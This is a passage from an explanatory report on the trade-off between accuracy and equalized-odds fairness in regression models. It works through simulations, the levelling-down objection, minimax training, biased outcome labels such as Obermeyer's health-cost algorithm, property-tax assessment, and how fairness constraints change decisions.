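The largest differences come from the number of protected groups. Lai and Guan's unconstrained model had the same error in both experiments, but its KPC was 0.130 for the percentage of Black residents and 0.259 for the three percentages together. The second experiment therefore had a larger violation to remove. Turning a percentage into two groups leaves less of a violation to remove, because differences in how a model treats communities within each group no longer affect the score.

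Studies also differ in whether the model uses the sensitive attribute. Xi and Yu's algorithm includes it in the training inputs, while Lai and Guan leave it out, as do Romano and colleagues. Leaving out the percentage of Black residents does little on its own if the other racial percentages remain, because the percentage of white residents is an obvious proxy for it. A fair model then has to ignore several features or balance them against one another.

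The type of model seems to matter less. Lai and Guan found similar results when they repeated their comparison with linear models instead of neural networks. In Romano and colleagues' simulation, by contrast, equalized odds greatly reduced the accuracy of a single linear equation because different features mattered in each group.

Studies that only partly enforce equalized odds can understate how much exact equalized odds would raise RMSE. FairICP removed 88% of the KPC for the percentage of Black residents and raised RMSE by 7%. In the two-input example, removing 88% of the squared partial correlation, the closest equivalent to KPC, raises RMSE by 3.6%, while exact equalized odds raises it by 8%. If the crime data behave similarly, removing the remaining 12% of the KPC could double the increase in RMSE.

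The small sample makes all of these results less certain. In Lai and Guan's experiment with one percentage, FairICP's average MSE was 0.046 higher than the baseline's, but each model's MSE had a standard deviation of about 0.04 across random splits. A single split could easily have shown an increase twice as large, or none at all.

Small samples can also increase the loss of accuracy itself, especially with reweighting. Xi and Yu fitted 119 features to about 1,000 communities, and weighting some communities more than others reduces the usable information, as a smaller sample would. If the weights had the same effect as cutting the sample to 700 communities, the added overfitting alone would raise RMSE by about 3%, according to a standard formula for linear regression with normally distributed features. Part of the measured 8% may therefore come from having too few communities, and that part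 would shrink with more data.

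## Which groups gain accuracy and which lose it?

The increases in RMSE reported for medical use and crime are for the whole population. A minority has little effect on these figures, so its predictions can become much better or much worse while overall accuracy moves the other way. This happened in the simulation where Romano and colleagues fitted a single linear equation to two groups. Overall RMSE rose from 2.40 to 3.40. In the majority, which makes up 90% of the population, it nearly doubled, from 1.79 to 3.41, but in the minority it fell by 40%, from 5.48 to 3.31.

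### One equation for two groups

Everyone in the simulation has two features, X1 and X2, which both average zero. The outcome is three times X2 plus noise in the majority and three times X1 plus noise in the minority. In each group, the feature that affects the outcome has a standard deviation of 3, while the other feature and the noise each have a standard deviation of 1. The groups are therefore equally predictable and have the same distribution of outcomes.

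The model doesn't know anyone's group, so it has to use the same weights for everyone: Ŷ = b₁X1 + b₂X2. The groups' MSEs are

majority: 1 + b₁² + 9(3 − b₂)²

minority: 1 + 9(3 − b₁)² + b₂².

The ideal weights on X1 and X2 are 0 and 3 for the majority and 3 and 0 for the minority, so no single equation is ideal for both groups. Putting weight on X1 adds noise to the majority's predictions, but a weight below 3 leaves out part of what determines the minority's outcomes. X2 creates the same problem with the groups reversed.

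Minimising the total MSE gives weights of 1.5 on X1 and 2.96 on X2. The resulting model badly underestimates high outcomes in the minority. Among people whose outcome is 10 above the mean, its predictions average 9.8 above the mean for the majority but only 4.9 above it for the minority.

Here a linear model satisfies equalized odds only if its two coefficients are equal, and the most accurate such model sets both to 2.7. An analyst can get this model without a fairness penalty by giving each minority case nine times the weight of a majority case, so that the two groups count equally. The table shows how the results change as the minority's share of the total weight rises.

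| Minority's share of the weight in training | Weights on X1, X2 | RMSE, majority | RMSE, minority | Overall RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 3 | 1.00 | 9.54 | 3.16 |
| 10%, its share of the population | 1.50, 2.96 | 1.81 | 5.48 | 2.44 |
| 25% | 2.25, 2.89 | 2.48 | 3.80 | 2.64 |
| 50% | 2.70, 2.70 | 3.02 | 3.02 | 3.02 |
| Romano and colleagues' fair model | – | 3.41 | 3.31 | 3.40 |

Raising the share from 10% to 50% lowers the minority's MSE by 20.9 and raises the majority's by 5.8. The minority gains more than three times as much per person as the majority loses, but the majority has nine times as many people, so overall RMSE rises by 24%. A share of 25% gives the minority much of that gain and raises overall RMSE by only 8%.

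Romano and colleagues' fair model is less accurate for both groups than the equation with equal weights, so part of the majority's loss of accuracy in their experiment did not improve accuracy for the minority.

### The levelling-down objection

In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell object to fairness methods that achieve equality by making predictions worse for the better-served group. They call this levelling down, and are concerned with cases where one group's loss isn't needed for another group's gain. For example, a hospital could equalise detection rates in cancer screening by missing more cancers in the group with the higher rate. They argue that levelling down is rarely justified, especially in medicine, where accuracy is valuable in itself.

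By this standard, most of the majority's loss in the simulation isn't levelling down, because no single linear equation can bring the minority's RMSE to 3.02 while keeping the majority's below 3.02. The further increase in the majority's RMSE to 3.41 is harder to defend, because the minority's RMSE also ended up higher than necessary.

In the earlier example of a survey that is noisier for one group, equalized odds made predictions less accurate for one group without improving them for the other. It raised one group's MSE from 0.5 to 0.8 and left the other's at 0.8. Equalized odds also does not always favour the group that an agency wants to protect. In the two-input example, it made the model underestimate medical use in districts where that group's share was high.

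Levelling down also happens outside simulations. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) examined a system that Meta introduced to comply with a legal settlement. The system reduced disparities on the settlement's measures, but it raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities. The settlement's measures did not guard against this.

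### Minimising the worst group's error

One alternative is to make the highest group error as low as possible and let the other groups have lower errors where possible. *Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2020) presents training methods for this goal, called minimax fairness. No group has a higher error under a minimax model than under a model of the same type that gives every group the same error. Diana and colleagues point out that the best equal-error model can be built by starting from a minimax model and deliberately worsening the predictions for the better-served groups.

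Their basic method trains a model repeatedly:

1. Weight each group by its share of the population and train a model.
2. Increase the weights of the groups, with larger increases for those with larger errors.
3. Retrain with the new weights, and repeat steps 2 and 3.
4. Make each final prediction with a model chosen at random from all the rounds.

In Romano and colleagues' simulation, the minority starts with about three times the majority's RMSE, so its weight in training grows. The best minimax equation gives both features a coefficient of 2.7. It is also the best linear model under equalized odds, because the two groups are equally predictable.

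With the noisy survey, a minimax model can leave the groups' MSEs at 0.5 and 0.8, since nothing can improve the second group's predictions. But it violates equalized odds, because people with the same medical use get more accurate predictions in one group than in the other. An agency that cares about how well each group is served should prefer the minimax model, but if it insists that people with the same medical use have the same chance of each prediction, it has to accept the extra error.

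Other proposals also limit how far a group's position may fall. Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend minimum acceptable rates for every group, such as a minimum share of cancers detected. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) combines equality with a baseline for each group, which rules out levelling down. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) compares criteria for accepting or rejecting applicants. Giving fairness more weight can lower a group's acceptance rate under an equality criterion, but never under a criterion focused on the worst-off group.

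### Collecting more data on the minority

Better data can sometimes reduce the conflict between fairness and accuracy. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018) recommends collecting more training cases or measuring more informative features, either of which may improve both. It also estimates how each group's error falls as the sample grows, which helps an analyst decide whether to pay for more cases. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024) notes that such forecasts assume the new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones. Records from a different hospital or region may not meet that assumption. Chi and colleagues look for better training methods instead, because in some fields more data are too expensive or impossible to collect.

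The linear model in Romano and colleagues' simulation already had weights close to the best possible for a single equation, so more cases wouldn't have helped. Predicting the minority's outcomes more accurately required a richer model, such as one with a separate equation for each group.

An agency that must use a single equation has to decide how much weight to give each group's error and how many cases to collect from each group. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, treat these as separate decisions. Their frontier is the set of models for which no alternative reduces either group's error, or the gap between the groups' errors, without increasing another of these three quantities. The models in the table above with minority shares from 0 to 50% trace part of this frontier. Fallah and colleagues measure fairness by the difference between the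 groups' MSEs, so their results don't directly concern equalized odds.

They find that limited data can shift error from one group to the other. The agency wants to minimise a weighted total of the two groups' errors, and estimating the model from a sample always raises that total above what the best possible equation would give. But one group's error can still fall if the other's rises enough to outweigh the fall. When an agency knows the distribution of the features and has a large sample, each group's error rises in only about half of possible samples. A small rise in the total can therefore hide a larger shift between groups, and the model may favour one group more than the agency intended.

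How many cases to collect from each group depends on what the agency already knows. Suppose it knows the distribution of the features in each group, perhaps from a census, and needs to collect only outcomes. Fallah and colleagues' rule for the numbers of cases in two groups, r and b, is then approximately

n_r / n_b = λσ_rρ_r / [(1 − λ)σ_bρ_b],

where λ is the weight on group r's error, σ is the standard deviation of a group's noise and ρ measures the spread of its features. If the groups have equal weights and equal noise, but the features are twice as spread out in one of them, that group should supply two thirds of the cases.

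The rule changes if the agency must also learn the distribution of the features from the sample. Estimating that distribution adds an error that grows with the squared difference between the groups' coefficients. When the coefficients differ greatly, the best sample has closer to equal numbers from each group, even if one group's error counts for more. By this reasoning, sampling in proportion to population would be a poor choice for groups as different as those in Romano and colleagues' simulation.

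### Should the model use race as an input?

Knowing each person's group can improve predictions for both groups, as in Romano and colleagues' second simulation, where the features' weights are reversed between the groups. The majority again makes up 90% of the population. The outcome is 2X1 + X2 plus noise in the majority and X1 + 2X2 plus noise in the minority. X1 and X2 have the same distribution in both groups, so they don't indicate which group a person belongs to. The table gives the RMSEs of neural networks trained on 500 cases, with and without the sensitive attribute, A, as an input.

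| Model | Majority | Minority | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained, without A | 1.020 | 1.659 | 1.098 |
| Trained towards equalized odds, without A | 1.303 | 1.240 | 1.297 |
| Unconstrained, with A | 1.007 | 1.175 | 1.025 |
| Trained towards equalized odds, with A | 1.061 | 1.053 | 1.061 |

Romano and colleagues' table appears to swap the labels "majority" and "minority". The overall RMSE in the first row makes sense only if the group with an RMSE of 1.020 is 90% of the population. If that group were 10%, the overall RMSE would be about 1.61.

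Equalized odds adds much less error overall when the model uses A, and the fair model with A is more accurate for each group than the fair model without it. Without A, the minority gained accuracy, but the majority's RMSE rose by 28%. When the model used A, the majority's RMSE rose by 5% and the minority's fell by 10%.

Without A, the most accurate equation averages the two groups' equations in proportion to their sizes, which gives weights of 1.9 and 1.1. Among people whose outcome is 6 above the mean, its predictions average 4.9 above the mean in the majority and 4.1 in the minority. The model therefore violates equalized odds, even though it has neither A nor any proxy for it, because its weights fit the majority better. Giving both features a weight of 1.5 would satisfy equalized odds, with an RMSE of 1.22 in each group.

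A model that uses A can apply the right equation to each group. With enough data, it would reach an RMSE of 1 in both groups and satisfy equalized odds exactly, so there would be no trade-off. The unconstrained network with A still failed the fairness test, probably because only about 50 of its 500 training cases came from the minority. Collecting more minority data would help both accuracy and fairness here.

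When proxies are present, leaving out race achieves even less, because a flexible model can use them to predict a person's group. In the simulation where only one feature matters in each group, someone with X1 = 4 and X2 = 1 has a 99% chance of belonging to the minority, because large values of X1 are rare in the majority.

Leaving out race also prevents a model from correcting a feature that is biased by group, such as the earlier survey that overstates medical use where A is high.

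### Demographic parity without the attribute

The most detailed recent work on this choice concerns demographic parity instead of equalized odds. Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, adjust an existing model's predictions with or without knowing each case's group. They also tested the common shortcut of guessing the group from the other features and then applying that group's correction.

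Each cell in the table gives the approximate rise in RMSE, calculated from the reported MSEs, followed by the share of the original gap between the groups' predictions that remained.

| Dataset and groups | Group known | Group unknown | Group guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime, white or non-white majority | 28%, 13% left | 38%, 9% left | 31%, 23% left |
| Law School, white or non-white students | 1%, 11% left | 2%, 11% left | 1%, 37% left |
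| Adult, men or women | under 1%, 6% left | 3%, 7% left | 0%, 85% left |

On the crime data, parity reduced accuracy noticeably more when the group was unknown. When the group was known, error rose 28%, close to the earlier rough estimate of 27% for full parity. Guessing the group seems to reduce accuracy less than using probabilities, but it leaves more of the gap, and on Adult it barely reduced the gap. When a guess is wrong, the method applies the wrong correction.

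When the group is unknown, Generali Lince and colleagues use the probability that a case belongs to each group. Each case gets a score,

Δ = P(group 1 | X) / P(group 1) − P(group 2 | X) / P(group 2),

and the method matches cases with positive and negative scores and gives them a common prediction. Suppose the groups are equally large, and one community has a 90% chance of being in group 1 while another has a 40% chance. Their scores are 1.6 and −0.4. If the method matches them and their original predictions are 8 and 3, the common prediction is

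(0.4 × 8 + 1.6 × 3) / (0.4 + 1.6) = 4.

The first community's prediction changes by 4 and the second's by 1, so predictions tend to change most for cases whose features most clearly reveal their group.

When an agency wants only partial parity, the choice of penalty also affects whose predictions change. A penalty based on the squared Wasserstein distance, which measures how far predictions must move to make the groups' distributions match, shifts everyone's predictions part of the way. One based on total variation, which measures how much the distributions fail to overlap, merges some matched predictions completely and leaves others unchanged. The unchanged pairs are those where merging would add the most error, so the people with the largest disparities may see no improvement. In the experiments, the Wasserstein penalty generally gave a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness, even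 when fairness was measured by total variation.

### Legal limits on using race

US law may limit the use of race even where it would make predictions more accurate for everyone. A letter from HHS, the US health department, explains that a 2024 rule requires covered health programmes to take reasonable steps to identify and reduce the risk of discrimination when they use patient care tools that have race as an input. A court struck down some of the rule's provisions in October 2025, but the rest remain in force, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026).

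In July 2026, HHS also ended liability for unintentional racial disparities under its regulations for Title VI, the civil rights law that covers programmes receiving federal funds. Intentional discrimination is still illegal, and the department will consider statistical disparities as part of the evidence for it. Under this standard, a model that makes different predictions for people whose records differ only by race is probably more open to legal challenge than one that never uses race as an input.

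Lending law is stricter. Fallah and colleagues note that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders from basing decisions on race or sex, and that people commonly read it as ruling out separate models for different groups.

An agency can use fair dummies or minimax training without using race as an input, but it would then give up the extra accuracy that both groups gained in Romano and colleagues' second simulation when the model used group membership as an input.

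## Is a higher measured error always a real loss?

A rise in RMSE is a real loss only if the recorded outcome is what the agency wants to predict. Records of medical use and crime approximate the care people need and the crimes they commit, and may do so less accurately for some groups than for others. A model that fits these records less closely could therefore be closer to the truth. Fairness also may not have to raise error on the recorded outcome, since researchers have found cases where fairness and accuracy improved together.

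### An accurate model of the wrong outcome

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial algorithm that US health systems use to choose patients for programmes with dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The algorithm uses one year's insurance claims to predict a patient's total medical costs the next year. It does not use race as an input.

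The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. It compared the algorithm's scores with how ill the patients were and how much their care later cost.

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic conditions at the 97th percentile of scores | 4.8 | 3.8 |

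Black and White patients with the same score had roughly the same costs, but the Black patients were considerably sicker. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, discrimination and lower trust in the health system.

Patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above this cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients above the cut-off from 17.7% to 46.5%.

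They also trained three new models on the hospital's data, each to predict a different outcome. The table describes the patients that each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Outcome the model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Costs of emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
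| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The model of chronic conditions is the worst of the three at selecting patients with high costs and the best at selecting patients with many chronic conditions. The patients it selects account for 27% less spending than those the cost model selects, but they have 41% more chronic conditions. An agency that measured error only against cost would see a switch from the cost model to this one as a loss of accuracy.

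Obermeyer and colleagues recommend changing the outcome the algorithm predicts instead of adding a statistical correction for race. The algorithm's manufacturer repeated their analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Predicting a combination of health and cost reduced this excess to 7,758.

The outcome in MEPS, the medical survey, is a count of visits and nights in hospital, and this count may have the same weakness. In the hospital's data, outpatient visits, emergency visits and hospital days add up to an average of 5.6 for White patients and 5.4 for Black patients. Yet Black patients had an average of 1.9 active chronic illnesses, compared with 1.2 for White patients. A model that predicted this total of visits and days perfectly would make the two groups look about equally needy.

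### Crime that the police record

Unreported crime can distort comparisons between places. Suppose two communities each have 10 assaults per 1,000 residents. If victims report 60% of them in one community and 40% in the other, the recorded rates are 6 and 4. Heavier policing can raise the recorded rate, because officers discover more crime where they look for it.

Obermeyer and colleagues, citing a 2016 study by Lum and Isaac, note that policing algorithms predict measured crime, which partly reflects closer scrutiny of some groups. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) cites evidence that arrest rates for some crimes differ greatly between groups that commit them at similar rates.

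This evidence applies only loosely to the Communities and Crime dataset, whose outcome is the violent crime rate, not arrests. Violent crime figures probably depend less on where officers patrol and more on whether victims call the police, so the direction of any bias is hard to guess.

### Equalized odds can preserve the bias

Equalized odds compares people with the same recorded outcome, so it can't correct for records that mean different things in different groups. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of police who are more likely to unfairly decide that members of minorities have violated parole. A model can reproduce that bias and still satisfy equalized odds.

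Suppose that in each of two equally large groups, half the people need 4 medical visits a year and half need 8. People in group 0 get all the visits they need, but people in group 1 get only half, so their records show 2 or 4 visits. The table gives four models' predictions for people who need 4 visits and people who need 8.

| Model predicts | Group 0 | Group 1 | RMSE against records | Equalized odds by record | RMSE against need | Equalized odds by need |
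|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The record | 4, 8 | 2, 4 | 0 | yes | 2.24 | no |
| The need | 4, 8 | 4, 8 | 2.24 | no | 0 | yes |
| The average record at each level of need | 3, 6 | 3, 6 | 1.58 | no | 1.58 | yes |
| 4.5 for everyone | 4.5, 4.5 | 4.5, 4.5 | 2.18 | yes | 2.50 | yes |

Someone who saw only the records would consider the first model perfectly accurate and fair. But it predicts 4 visits for people in group 1 who need 8. The second model predicts everyone's needs correctly, but the same person would consider it inaccurate and unfair.

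The third model uses only a measure of need, perhaps from a medical examination, so it gives people with equal needs equal predictions. But it violates equalized odds by record. Among people with 4 recorded visits, it predicts 3 for those in group 0, who need 4, and 6 for those in group 1, who need 8. With no other information, a model must ignore need to satisfy equalized odds by record, as the last model does. Enforcing equalized odds by record would increase the error against both records and need.

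An agency can discover this problem only by checking the records against a separate measure of what it cares about, such as the laboratory results in the hospital study or a survey that asks people about crimes they didn't report.

### When a constraint improves accuracy

Blum and Stangl show that a fairness constraint can sometimes undo the damage from biased data. They study yes-or-no predictions where the training data misrepresent a disadvantaged group but not an advantaged one. Their main result concerns equal opportunity, which requires the same true positive rate in each group. Equalized odds also requires the same false positive rate.

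Suppose the best possible classifier predicts that 300 people in each group will repay a loan, and 200 of each 300 do. The training data include everyone in group A but leave out two thirds of the repayers in group B. Of the 300 people in group B, about 67 who repaid and 100 who didn't remain in the data. An unconstrained model would make fewer errors on these data, about 67 instead of 100, by predicting that all of them will default.

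Equal opportunity prevents this. A model that rejects all the repayers in group B must also reject all those in group A, where errors would rise from 100 to 200. Total errors would rise from 200 to 267, so training keeps the correct predictions for both groups. The constrained model has a higher error than the unconstrained one on the biased training data, but a lower error in the real population.

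The proof assumes that data is unlimited and that the best classifier has the same error rate and the same share of positive predictions in both groups. These assumptions imply that the groups have equal base rates. If group B makes up at most a third of the population and the best classifier is wrong less than a quarter of the time, equal opportunity recovers that classifier however strong the bias is. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to other distributions and types of classifier, provided that the best classifier is fair and meets a robustness condition.

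Equalized odds is less reliable than equal opportunity. Blum and Stangl prove that it works as well when positive cases are missing from the data, but not when some of them carry the wrong label. Suppose a classifier is perfect, but the records wrongly list some of group B's repayers as defaulters. The classifier then appears to make false positive errors in group B and none in group A, so equalized odds rules it out. Medical records that leave out needed care are more like these wrong labels than like missing cases, so the result gives little reason to expect equalized odds to improve predictions of medical need.

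### Property taxes

Accuracy and fairness can also improve together when an agency collects better data. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) studies the models that US counties use to estimate home values for property tax. It uses 26 million sales from 2018 to 2023, covering 2,844 of the country's 3,007 counties.

Assessors typically know less about a house than its buyer does, so their estimates tend to fall too close to the local average. Owners of cheap homes then pay too much tax and owners of expensive homes too little. Suppose a county values a $100,000 home at $150,000 and a $300,000 home at $250,000. The assessments are 150% and 83% of the prices, and their average error is 33%. If better data change the assessments to $120,000 and $280,000, the average error falls to 13% and the tax becomes less unequal.

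Smith and colleagues ran two experiments. In one, they compared linear models that used three characteristics of each home with models that used all the characteristics available in the county. In the other, they started from counties' existing assessments and added public census data about each neighbourhood, such as income and education but not race.

| Added information | Counties tested | Significant change in both accuracy and fairness | Both improved | One improved at the other's expense |
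|---|---|---|---|---|
| More characteristics of the home | 2,059 | 908 | 907 | 1 |
| Census data on the neighbourhood | 1,619 | 238 | 229 | 9 |

Trade-offs were extremely rare among the counties with significant changes. But most counties in the census experiment had no significant change in both measures, so the added data often made little detectable difference.

Fairness here means that owners of cheap and expensive homes pay tax at the same rate, which is not equalized odds. Overvaluing cheap homes and undervaluing expensive ones is also a prediction error, so it makes sense that better data reduce both error and unfairness. But appeals can make assessments more accurate overall while shifting more of the tax onto cheaper homes. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed their assessments four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth.

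The study also treats the sale price as a home's true value. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that prices may reflect discrimination and cite research that found homes in majority-Black neighbourhoods were undervalued by up to 23% compared with similar homes elsewhere.

### Why these results don't contradict the mathematics

A constraint can't lower the minimum error when the population, outcome, inputs and type of model all stay the same. In the work on biased data, the constraint lowered error on a different population from the one in the training data. The property-tax models used new inputs, and the existing assessments weren't the best possible predictions.

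The two-input example shows how both can be true. With the original survey, the unconstrained model has an RMSE of 0.655. If the agency reduces the variance of the survey's noise from 1 to 0.25 and uses a model that satisfies equalized odds, the RMSE falls 32% to 0.447, so the agency improves both fairness and accuracy. But an unconstrained model using the better survey would have an RMSE of 0.433, so equalized odds still raises error by 3%.

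The comparison an agency should make depends on its options. If it is choosing between its current model and a fair model that uses better data, the fair model may be better on every measure. If it will collect the better data either way, the relevant figure is the 3% loss in accuracy.

### A gain too small to trust

Reported gains in accuracy can also come from noise. Xi and Yu tested FairReweighing, their method of weighting training cases, on data from 22,407 law students. The models predicted first-year grades, and the sensitive attribute was race (Black or white).

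| Model | MSE | R² | Separation ratio (1 is fair) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.073 | 0.526 | 1.240 |
| FairReweighing, neighbours | 0.074 | 0.543 | 1.032 |
| FairReweighing, kernel | 0.079 | 0.516 | 1.036 |

The version that counts neighbours has a higher R² than the baseline but also a slightly higher MSE, so the two measures give opposite answers about whether fairness improved accuracy. On the same test cases, a higher R² always means a lower MSE. The figures imply an outcome variance of about 0.154 for the baseline and 0.162 for the fair model, a gap too large to come from rounding. Perhaps the models had different random splits, or one of the figures is wrong.

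RMSE falls by 2% when the change is calculated from the R² values and rises by 1% when it is calculated from the MSEs. Xi and Yu report averages over 20 splits but not how much the results varied, so neither difference is good evidence of a real change in accuracy. The reduction in the separation ratio is much larger and easier to believe.

Xi and Yu's experiments with photographs of faces show a similar inconsistency. When a neural network predicted one person's ratings of attractiveness, FairReweighing reduced the MSE from 0.188 to about 0.17. When it predicted the average ratings of 60 people, FairReweighing raised the MSE from 0.092 to about 0.10. Xi and Yu consider these results uninformative because the unconstrained models already came close to satisfying equalized odds.

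### The case that equalized odds leads to worse decisions

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, argue that equalized odds can make outcomes worse even by the standards of people who care about disadvantaged groups. They study yes-or-no decisions with a limited number of places, such as college admissions. Their version of equalized odds requires a college to admit the same share of each group among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and likewise among those who would not.

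Nilforoshan and colleagues consider decision makers who want both more graduates and more diversity but disagree about how much diversity matters. These decision makers agree on which applicants are worth admitting and on how to rank applicants within each group. For almost every possible population, any policy that satisfies the condition has an alternative that they would all prefer and that needs no more places. The researchers also prove a similar result for ordinary equalized odds.

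An efficient policy admits the best applicants in each group, down to some cut-off. If it must also admit future graduates at the same rate in both groups, one group's cut-off determines the other's, and the number of places then fixes both. Neither cut-off can be adjusted to equalize admission rates among applicants who wouldn't graduate, so those rates match only by coincidence.

A policy that satisfies both requirements therefore usually has to reject an applicant who is more likely to graduate than someone it admits from the same group. Swapping the two would increase the expected number of graduates without changing the mix of groups. The college could then give up part of this gain to admit a more diverse class. In a simulation with 100,000 applicants, an alternative policy produced more graduates and a more diverse class.

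The theorem also matters for regression, because if a model's predictions satisfy equalized odds, so does any decision that applies one cut-off to them. The theorem assumes that applicants' estimated value to the college varies continuously, with no large groups of applicants sharing exactly the same value. "Almost every" means that the exceptions are negligible, in the sense that a line takes up none of a page's area.

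One reply is that the decision makers in the theorem don't value equal treatment for its own sake. Someone who thinks equally deserving applicants should have equal chances could reasonably accept a policy that produces fewer graduates. The theorem also doesn't give the size of the loss, which may be small, and it concerns policies that satisfy the condition exactly. An approximately fair policy might avoid most of the loss, as in the two-input example, where removing the last part of the violation caused the largest loss.

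The better policy may also be hard to put into practice. It can require different cut-offs for different groups, which the law may forbid. An agency would also have to estimate each person's chance of success, and if it uses biased records, the policy that looks better may not be better. Nilforoshan and colleagues favour choosing policies by their expected consequences, but acknowledge that it is difficult to estimate those consequences and to find out what people value.

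### From prediction error to decisions

A change in RMSE matters to the public only if it changes what an agency does. Suppose the agency in the two-input example funds a health programme in the 3% of districts with the highest predicted medical use. The table compares the unconstrained model, the best model that satisfies equalized odds, and the raw survey estimate. The last two columns are in standard deviations above the average district.

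| Prediction | RMSE | Average medical use in chosen districts | Average A in chosen districts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.655 | 1.71 | 1.50 |
| Equalized odds (half the survey estimate) | 0.707 | 1.60 | 0.80 |
| Raw survey estimate | 1.000 | 1.60 | 0.80 |

Equalized odds raises RMSE by only 8%, but it replaces about a third of the chosen districts. The new districts have slightly lower medical use on average, and far fewer of their residents belong to the group that A measures. Using the raw survey estimate instead raises RMSE by another 41% but changes none of the choices, because halving every estimate leaves the districts in the same order. If the agency paid each district in proportion to its predicted use above some minimum, the size of the predictions would matter as well as their order.

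People can also override a model. In the hospital study, patients with scores above the 55th percentile were referred to their doctors for review, and people who enrolled in the programme accounted for only 1.3% of patient records. Of these people, 19.2% were Black. The share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had chosen those with the worst predicted health at each score. The doctors corrected only a small part of the bias, and a better outcome measure would have helped more.

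Being chosen for police patrols may be a burden as well as a benefit. If Y were the recorded crime rate, the same switch to equalized odds would move patrols away from districts with a high A. Residents might welcome fewer unnecessary stops or resent losing protection, and the RMSE doesn't show which. Patrols can also affect the data used to judge the model. If officers record more crime where the model sends them, its predictions will look more accurate the following year, even if the underlying crime rate hasn't changed.
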